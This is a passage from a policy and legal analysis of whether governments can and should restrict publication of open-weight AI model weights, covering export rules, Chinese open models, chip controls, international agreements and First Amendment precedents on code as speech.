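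Rules for cloud companies therefore seem worthwhile even though some people get around them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms that provide access to models are often best placed to act. *Responsibility follows control*, a post on the blog dri.es, would similarly apply each rule to whoever controls the relevant decision. It says governments should block a release only when product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time.

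A business with auditors and a reputation to protect will usually delete a banned model from its own machines if it knows it has one. Anysphere built a Cursor product on a model from Moonshot, and some businesses that use Cursor may never have heard of Moonshot. A ban on use would therefore have to require software suppliers to disclose which models their products contain.

After a model's weights are published, a government can still prevent most business use, but it can do little to stop a determined criminal from using the model. To keep a model from criminals, the government has to act before release, and so does every other government whose firms could publish an equally capable model.

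### Export law and published weights

The United States once wrote an export rule for model weights, but it did not apply to published weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last week of the Biden administration, required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, with exceptions for many companies in close allies such as Japan and Germany. It placed no new restrictions on customers abroad using the models through hosted services.

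According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open models and any closed model trained with less computing power than a developer would need to match the best open one. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a company could export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 without a licence, even though that model exceeded the 10^26 threshold.

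Under this rule, Firm A would have needed a licence to sell its weights to an ordinary company in Brazil, while Firm B could have posted an equally capable model for anyone in Brazil or China to download. Publishing a model removed the control on it, and each stronger open model would also have freed more closed models from control. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that exempting open weights was consistent with its general practice, and cited NTIA's 2024 report. There is some logic to this, because a licence cannot make a public file secret again. But the bureau also wanted time to understand each generation of models and develop safety measures before the weights spread around the world, and an open release doesn't allow for that.

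The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The law firm Steptoe reported that the bureau would not enforce the rule, which would have imposed the first export controls on model weights. According to Baker McKenzie, another law firm, the bureau planned to publish a formal notice and a replacement rule but gave no timeline.

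A new rule could treat posting weights online as an export. Just Security argues that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would destroy the core of open access, and that the rule would do little about domestic misuse. Anyone who passed the check could still send the weights abroad. An export control on open weights would therefore work only if it stopped publication altogether, which would raise free-speech objections.

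Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Because weight files spread so easily, a good chokepoint has to come before publication or involve something harder to copy. Governments could therefore control closed weights that a firm wants to send abroad, or advanced chips, which few companies can make and inspectors can count.

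The June 2026 directive against Anthropic, which Khawam discusses first, was aimed at a much worse chokepoint. It restricted a hosted service that the company could already monitor and switch off, and foreign customers had other options. Besides GLM-5.2, Lawfare mentions an open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, that Rio de Janeiro's city government published two days after the directive.

### The July debate over Chinese models

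Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). In the eleven days between, American and British evaluators tested the model's hacking skills, officials threatened restrictions and the industry wrote its open letter. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) says the release squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. But no American official had the power to order Moonshot to keep the weights private, so the debate in Washington was mostly about what Americans could do with them once they were published.

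Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* lists what alarmed national security officials: sophisticated coding ability, open weights, low cost and a lack of guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios pointed out that the United States did not yet have detailed safety standards for its own. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote on 24 July that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List, which would largely cut off American access to their models.

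The administration had other options besides the Entity List and the proposed conditions on hosting. Axios reported that, in 2025, security agencies had considered an advisory discouraging companies from using Chinese models, and the Commerce Department had circulated draft supply-chain rules. One source told Axios that what was happening was "slower and more durable" than a ban, and mentioned procurement rules, threats to use the Entity List and public pressure on American companies that used the models. In early August, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that officials were still negotiating over access and procurement, separately from the White House testing framework.

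These measures could greatly reduce business use. A defence contractor is unlikely to risk its contracts for a cheaper model, even if the law does not formally forbid using it. Tom's Hardware notes that an outright ban would be hard to enforce because companies can run the weights on private infrastructure, but most large companies would probably obey it.

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei objected that such a ban would not stop bad actors, and he seems right, since a criminal could still use Kimi K3 to attack a hospital. Supporters of restrictions can give other reasons for them. If a Chinese model has a hidden backdoor or writes insecure code, a ban protects the businesses that would have used it. Sharma describes the Chinese laboratories' strategy as giving away the weights and selling products around them, so a ban might also reduce the revenue that pays for their next model.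 But a company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers may pay the developer nothing, so the lost revenue could be small.

In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) would apply his mandatory safety tests to Chinese models too. This looks better than a ban based on nationality, because a Chinese laboratory that wanted American customers would have a reason to build a safer model. But that incentive depends on the laboratory caring about the American market. If the Chinese laboratory Moonshot published a model that had failed the tests, American businesses would have to avoid it, but criminals everywhere could still download it.

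### What Beijing could do

Webster points out that the Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, through the law or by other means. He infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as unacceptable risks. Open release has brought Chinese companies users around the world and attention that helps them find investors and staff. It also undercuts American companies that charge high prices.

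Some observers expect Beijing to restrict open models once dissidents can use them against the Communist Party. Webster doubts this, because the government already monitors online life and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to prompt restrictions. In a July speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

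On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, as AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

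Like the American rule of January 2025, the Chinese draft doesn't restrict hosted access and exempts what is already public. But the American rule placed no condition on a developer about to publish, whereas the draft's simplified licence would be one. If the final rules treat a first release as an export, officials could hold back one dangerous model without ending open source in general.

*MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. This requirement did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Still, people who want frontier weights kept private should probably pay more attention to how Beijing uses export licences than to the Entity List, because refusing a licence would keep the weights from criminals as well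 as businesses.

### Slowing open models by limiting chips

Amodei argues that limits on chips also help against misuse, because they hamper the training of models that American law cannot reach. Chip limits keep models from criminals better than a ban on business use would, because nobody can download a model that a laboratory could not train. Restricting distillation could also help, since he thinks distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier.

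Earlier chip controls had a large gap because they stopped companies in China from buying the best chips but not from renting them in other countries. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes this problem and bills to fix it. The January 2025 rule would have told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if certain foreign customers wanted help training a model large enough to be covered, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

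A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with remote use more directly. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times also reported in November, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all remote access to these chips. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, so the figure is only a rough guide.

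Less frequent releases would increase the average lag of open models even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Suppose a laboratory publishes a model every six months, and each is five months behind the best closed model on the day it comes out. Just before the next release, the laboratory's best open model is 11 months behind, so the average lag is eight months. If the chip rule caused the laboratory to publish once a year instead, the lag would grow from five months to 17 between releases and average 11, three months more than before. Releases from other laboratories in between would reduce this effect, and it would be larger if the chip shortage also made the models weaker.

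Chip limits may also encourage open release. Webster notes that Chinese companies struggle to serve users while training their next models, because they have too few chips for both. A company in that position has more reason to publish its weights and let others pay for the servers. Tighter limits could therefore lead to fewer Chinese frontier models, with a larger share of them open.

Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that semiconductor controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Just Security agrees that export controls may delay rivals, but argues that they can no longer decide who leads in AI once open releases have spread innovation around the world. These criticisms are serious if the aim of chip controls is to win a race, but they matter less if the aim is only to give defenders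 a few more months to prepare.

### What a domestic ban would gain

A ban on American open releases can delay public access to an ability only until someone abroad publishes a model that has it. AISI estimated in July that the leading open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. Suppose Firm B matches the best closed model on 1 January and would publish the weights that day. If the law stops Firm B, then on that estimate someone abroad will publish an equally capable model between May and August.

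The gain is smaller if Firm B is behind the frontier itself. The table gives the delay in months.

| When Firm B would publish | Foreign models trail by 4 months | Foreign models trail by 7 months | Foreign models trail by 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the best closed model | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 3 months after it | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 8 months after it | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If an American open-weight developer is eight months behind the frontier and foreign developers are seven months behind, a foreign model comes out first and a ban on open release would not delay the spread of dangerous abilities. That is close to the situation in December 2026, when the strongest open models are Chinese. A ban passed now would cause a delay only if an American developer would otherwise have overtaken the Chinese ones. The delay could reach a year if chip limits put foreign developers further behind or if China also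 restricted its developers.

The example assumes that the lag in hacking also applies to other dangers, which nobody has established, and that foreign developers keep their present pace. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) says China has gone from as much as five years behind to a few months behind, so the pace can change. The ban might slow Chinese laboratories slightly if they learn from American open models, or help them if developers who can no longer get American weights switch to Chinese ones. The example also assumes that nobody steals Firm A's weights and that its safeguards stop attackers from using the hosted model instead.

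Defenders would get the delay with each generation of models, as long as the ban and the gap lasted. They could use that time to find flaws with the hosted model's help, write repairs and install them. As an invented example, suppose a new model can exploit a flaw in 1,000 hospitals, a repair is ready on the first day, and each month 15% of the hospitals that are still vulnerable install it. After four months 478 hospitals would have the repair, after seven months 679, and after a year 858. A wider gap would help slow institutions most, and those are often the ones that attackers find easiest to break into.

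A delay of a few months would be much less useful against a biological attack. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could perhaps update their screening in that time, but a vaccination programme takes far longer. If the main fear is a pandemic, a domestic ban is of little use unless governments also extend the delay.

### What an international agreement would need

An agreement would have to include every country with a developer close to the frontier, because one developer outside it could end the delay for everyone by publishing its weights. At present the United States and China matter most. If developers in both countries stopped publishing, those elsewhere, such as France's Mistral, would matter more.

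The governments would also have to agree on which models were too dangerous to publish. They could adopt a shared test and apply it to versions of the models with the refusals removed. However, a good test for biological weapons contains dangerous information, and neither government would want to give its questions to the other. Each might have to test its own firms' models and share only the results, at least until they trusted each other more.

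An international agreement against publishing weights would be easier to verify than a treaty that limits training, which requires inspectors in data centres. When a company publishes a model, every government can download and test it. But a government could secretly arrange a leak and blame thieves. The agreement would therefore need minimum security standards for unpublished weights, a way to investigate leaks jointly, and penalties severe enough to deter a breach, because weights cannot be recalled once they are released.

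China would probably want something in return, since its companies would find it harder to sell hosted access with so few chips. The United States could offer more chips, but China might use them to train stronger models for its army, which is what Amodei fears most. Access to American chips in data centres outside China might be a better offer, because the United States could withdraw it after a breach. The November chip rule restricts this kind of access, so Washington could now offer to relax it.

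The United States and China might find it easiest to start with biology. Amodei thinks limited cooperation to prevent AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is also in China's interest, and the two governments could discuss it in the AI dialogue they agreed on in September. A first agreement could require each government to test whether its firms' most capable models would help with pandemic weapons, and to keep the weights of any model that failed from being published. Beijing could probably do this with its existing powers, but Washington would have more trouble because no federal statute clearly lets officials stop Firm B from publishing at home.

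## Whether the US Constitution permits a ban on publishing weights

If Congress gave officials the power to stop Firm B, the firm would probably challenge the law under the First Amendment's protection of speech. The outcome is hard to predict because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, let alone whether model weights are. The closest precedents come from lower courts and concern encryption programs, an article about the hydrogen bomb and files for printing guns.

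Firm B has a stronger free-speech claim than Firm A because posting a file for anyone to copy resembles publishing, while selling a hosted service looks more like ordinary commerce. Firm A would have little reason to sue over a closed-only rule, but it could make a free-speech argument if the government tried to control its model's output to customers. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that a model's output is speech. The law professor Peter Salib disagrees because he sees no protected speaker behind the output, but he thinks courts should still give some protection to tools that people use for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers.

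### How a court would judge the law

A prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that stops expression before publication. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop The New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that the government had to prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

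Mark and Scher distinguish outright prohibitions, which they call classic prior restraints, from licensing schemes, which they call administrative prior restraints. Courts can uphold a licensing scheme if its procedures are fair. They also apply different levels of scrutiny to a law depending on what it restricts and why.

| How the court sees the law | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| It regulates a product and does not restrict speech | A reasonable connection to a legitimate aim |
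| It restricts speech regardless of the subject or message | A substantial connection to an important aim (intermediate scrutiny) |
| It restricts speech because of the subject or message | A compelling aim and a narrowly tailored law (strict scrutiny) |
| It requires a licence to publish | Clear standards and fair procedures |
| It forbids a publication in advance on national security grounds | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage |

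More than one row can apply to the same law. The government would have an easy case if the court chose the first row and a very hard one if it chose the last. Much of the legal argument is therefore about how to describe weights.

### Encryption code

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed a licence for both the program and his academic paper, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper.

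In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the court ruled 2–1 for Bernstein in an opinion by Judge Betty Fletcher. Her reasoning depended on the difference between source code, which programmers write and read, and object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. She wrote that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code could do, but Fletcher rejected the idea that a little "direct functionality" strips expression of its constitutional protection.

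The export rules failed because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants no access to a court. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would immediately endanger the country, but it surely would make that argument about a dangerous AI model.

The ruling helps Firm B less than its fame suggests. In September 1999, Chief Judge Hug withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999), but that panel never ruled. Firm B's weights also look more like object code than source code. Fletcher expressly left open whether object code is protected, so Mark and Scher go too far in reading the decision as denying it protection.

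Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The government let him export a printed chapter containing code but said that an electronic version might need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Boyce Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He would consider what the code does when applying intermediate scrutiny, which would require the government to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rules would reduce them directly and materially. The government had just amended the rules, so he sent the case back without deciding whether they were valid.

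In 2001, a federal appeals court in New York upheld a ban on posting code that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The judges presumed that both source code and object code were speech, because a programmer might learn something from either. They still upheld the ban under intermediate scrutiny, because the law was aimed at the code's ability to unlock discs. Firm B could therefore lose even if it persuaded a court that weights are speech.

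### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he said he had based only on public sources. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts.

Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country get a bomb sooner by sparing it some failed approaches, though he did not think it would let anyone build one at home. The magazine objected that other countries would get the bomb eventually, but he answered that a delay can matter a great deal with weapons of mass destruction. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war.

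Supporters of a closed-only rule make nearly the same argument about weights, and this is their best precedent. It supports restricting information even if doing so would only slow an attacker down.

Warren's ruling has serious limits as a precedent. He relied heavily on a federal law against disclosing nuclear weapons data, and Congress has passed no such law for weights. He had evidence about a weapon that everyone knew could destroy cities. He could also block only part of the article, whereas a court cannot remove the dangerous parts of a finished model and let Firm B publish the rest.

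The injunction did not last either. Other people worked out the secret and newspapers printed it, so the government dropped the case. An appeals court then cancelled the order, and *The Progressive* published the article that November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. Firm B would certainly point this out if a Chinese laboratory were about to publish an equally capable model.

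### Gun files

The most recent appeals ruling concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state except licensed or registered gun manufacturers. The law resembles a rule that lets vetted users have a model's weights but forbids general release.

In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (February 2026), a federal appeals court held, in an opinion by Judge Krause, that the First Amendment can cover code but not "purely functional code". Anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. A court should consider the code's form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what, if anything, the code communicates.

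The company lost because its complaint listed file types without explaining which ones could program a printer or what they expressed. It had declined the lower court's offer to let it add details. The judges therefore did not decide whether gun files are speech or whether New Jersey may ban them. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protecting their code, provided they can persuade judges that it is expressive.

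The answers to most of Krause's questions would probably count against Firm B. Weights are lists of numbers, people use them mainly by loading them into a computer, and they communicate almost nothing to someone who opens the file. Krause also discusses earlier cases in which courts treated navigational charts as products, even though charts convey information. Firm B would do better on the question of purpose, since researchers exchange weights to study them. It should avoid Defense Distributed's mistake by bringing researchers to court who can explain what they learn from the file.

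The company has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Defense Distributed (2026) says appeals courts now disagree, and asks whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more" or only with additional signs of expression. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and in early December the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) showed no decision on whether to hear the appeal. A ruling for the company would help Firm B a good deal, but Firm B would still have to show that weights are communicative.

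### Whether weights are speech

Legal scholars disagree about whether it matters that people cannot read weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that it does. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow a small model's source code, but even an expert cannot understand its weights without running the model or doing heavy computational analysis. Unlike source code, which people use to express ideas to each other, weights mainly tell a machine what to do. In his view, a file is not speech just because researchers can learn from it. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing somebody a new padlock might be the best way to explain it, but that this does not make padlocks speech.

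Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, thinks it is irrelevant that people cannot read model weights. People cannot read the marks on a compact disc either, but the law protects the music. He considers a language model's weights to be data that encode a huge collection of human speech that developers have selected. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media in which the Supreme Court treated curating other people's speech as expression, even at enormous scale. He thinks the choice of training data expresses a point of view, because a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. He would apply strict scrutiny to laws that target the size, development or distribution of language models, though he does not think every such law would fail. His argument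 does not extend to models trained on things like protein folding.

Paradis seems right that the unreadability of weights cannot settle whether the First Amendment protects them, since an e-book is also a file of numbers that needs a machine to decode it. But his comparison fails because decoding an e-book gives the reader the author's words, while running a model produces answers to questions its developer never saw. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Rozenshtein and Doni Bloomfield make a similar point about outputs, noting that a chatbot may give an opinion that everyone at its developer rejects.

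The government's better argument is that people mostly want weights in order to use them. The dissenting judge in Bernstein's case observed that most people wanted encryption code to encrypt messages and had no interest in discussing it. That is probably even truer of weights, since someone who downloads Kimi K3 usually wants it to write software. However, this argument would weaken if researchers learned to read models' internals well and began to exchange weights as evidence for their theories.

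A restriction on weights can also burden speech even if the weights are not speech. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban the sale of a video game on the ground that the First Amendment does not protect its object code. A ban on weights might similarly violate the rights of people who use models to write or to find information. He answers that most users rely on hosted models and do not need the weights. Under a closed-only rule, that answer works for most people, but it is weaker for a newspaper that wants to analyse leaked documents without sending them to the company that hosts the model.

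Rozenshtein makes another exception for a developer that publishes weights as a protest, perhaps against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but he expects the government to win if the ban serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing the message and restricts no more speech than necessary.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model and the text that people create with it, but not the weights. Yet they would treat limits on both open release and hosted access as an administrative prior restraint. This is mostly caution, because a court might disagree with them about the weights or focus on the speech that a model helps people produce. They advise legislators to draft laws on the assumption that the level of protection is high. The paper supports licensing and is not a neutral survey. In *Constitutional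 Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) calls the analysis a starting point for future work.

### A flat ban or a test of danger

If courts treat weights as speech, the pure closed-only rule would be harder to defend than a licence with a danger threshold. Mark and Scher warn that outright prohibitions come close to classic prior restraints, which courts almost never uphold. Unless the government persuaded the court that no test is reliable enough, a flat ban would also be difficult to call narrowly tailored, because it would block even models that had passed every test.

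A flat ban does have one legal advantage. A rule that covers every model trained with more than 10^26 operations applies regardless of what a model can say, so a court might call it content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny. A rule based on a test for biological weapons would depend on whether the model gives certain instructions. Mark and Scher think a court could well call this a restriction on content and apply strict scrutiny. A legislature would then face an odd choice, because the broader law would be held to a more lenient standard than the precise one.

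The precise law still seems safer. Preventing mass death is about as compelling as a government aim can be, and a law that blocks only the models that could seriously contribute to it has a good chance of being narrow enough. Legislators could also improve the law's chances by basing it on tests of what an altered model can do, such as breaking into a simulated network, rather than on searches of its answers for forbidden words. A test for political bias would be much harder to defend, because officials could use it to block models whose opinions they disliked.

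The government would also need evidence that the ban reduces the harm directly and materially, as Junger's case requires, and this could be hard to provide. Firm B can argue that the ban achieves little if foreign developers will soon publish an equally capable model. The government can answer with Warren's point about time, but the benefit of a delay looks conjectural without a plan for how defenders will use it.

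Mark and Scher find some support for the government in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let the government forbid an American group to train listed terrorist organisations to resolve disputes peacefully, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. They infer that courts may accept a danger that is still somewhat speculative. But the law in that case covered help given to particular organisations or coordinated with them, whereas Firm B would be publishing to the whole world, including many people the government has no reason to fear.

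Congress could avoid licensing by making it a crime to publish a dangerous model. Courts generally treat punishment after publication differently from a prior restraint, so the government might not need the procedures that a licence requires. The law would still have to survive whatever level of scrutiny applied. If it failed to deter Firm B, the prosecution would begin after the weights had spread.

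### Safeguards for a licence to publish

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that nobody knows whether weights are speech, but argues that any regime for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible because the protections would give the law a better chance of surviving if courts later decide that weights are speech, and would give Firm B a fair hearing even if they decide otherwise.

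The main model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the board to decide quickly and, if it wanted to suppress a film, to go to court and prove that it could. A judge then had to rule promptly. Other cases also require officials to follow definite standards. In one, the Court struck down a city's licensing rule for newspaper boxes on its streets because the mayor could refuse a licence simply by saying that it was not in the public interest.

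The export rules in Bernstein's case show how a security agency can fall short.

| Safeguard | The export rules of the 1990s | A licence to publish weights |
|---|---|---|
| Definite standards | Officials asked whether an export suited national security and foreign policy | The law sets a limit on named dangerous abilities |
| A short deadline | 90 days, but no limit after referral to the President | The regulator must approve the release or go to court by a fixed date |
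| Prompt judicial review | None | A judge rules within weeks, and the weights stay private until then |
| Burden of proof on the government | Fletcher did not need to decide this | The regulator proves that the model exceeds the limit |

Suppose Firm B submits its model on 1 March and the regulator has 45 days. By 15 April the regulator must either license the release or ask a judge to forbid it, and the judge then has 60 days. Firm B would have an answer by mid-June, three and a half months after applying. A court might find that too slow, since a film censor could watch a film in an afternoon, but testing a frontier model takes much longer. Fletcher also objected less to the 90-day limit in the export rules than to officials being able to escape it by sending a case to the President.

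These safeguards conflict with making Firm B wait for a decision however late the regulator is. Courts have rejected licensing schemes that allow unlimited delay. Under a better rule, the licence would be granted automatically unless the regulator had gone to court by the deadline. A regulator that needed more time could ask the judge for a short extension and explain why. Getting an extension should take much less evidence than justifying a refusal.

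The burden of proof is the most demanding safeguard. The MONITOR Act would make the developer prove its model safe, which is legally risky when the developer wants to publish. Mark and Scher say the government must justify a refusal. Supreme Court justices have disagreed about whether the government must always start the lawsuit, so a law that makes Firm B sue might be upheld, but a drafter can't rely on that.

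Congress could account for uncertainty about misuse in the legal standard, so that the government would not have to prove that someone will use the model to kill people. If the law forbids publishing any model that completes more than six of 100 dangerous tasks with its refusals removed, the regulator has to prove only the model's score. Firm B could still argue that the limit was unreasonable, but Congress would have set it in public, before anyone knew whose model would fail.

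Secret evidence makes a fair hearing harder. Firm B cannot easily challenge its score on a biological test if the questions are too dangerous to show it. In the 1979 case, *The Progressive* asked Warren to lift his injunction, but his reply was classified and the magazine's side was not allowed to read it, according to MTSU. A statute could let Firm B's lawyers and an independent expert see the test once they had security clearances. It could also have a second laboratory repeat the test, so that the judge would not depend entirely on the regulator's score.

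A refusal should also expire, perhaps after six months, unless the government proves its case again. By then a foreign developer may have published an equally capable model, or hospitals may have fixed the flaws that made Firm B's model dangerous. Either way, the government would have little reason to keep the weights private, just as it had no reason to suppress Morland's article once newspapers had printed the secret.
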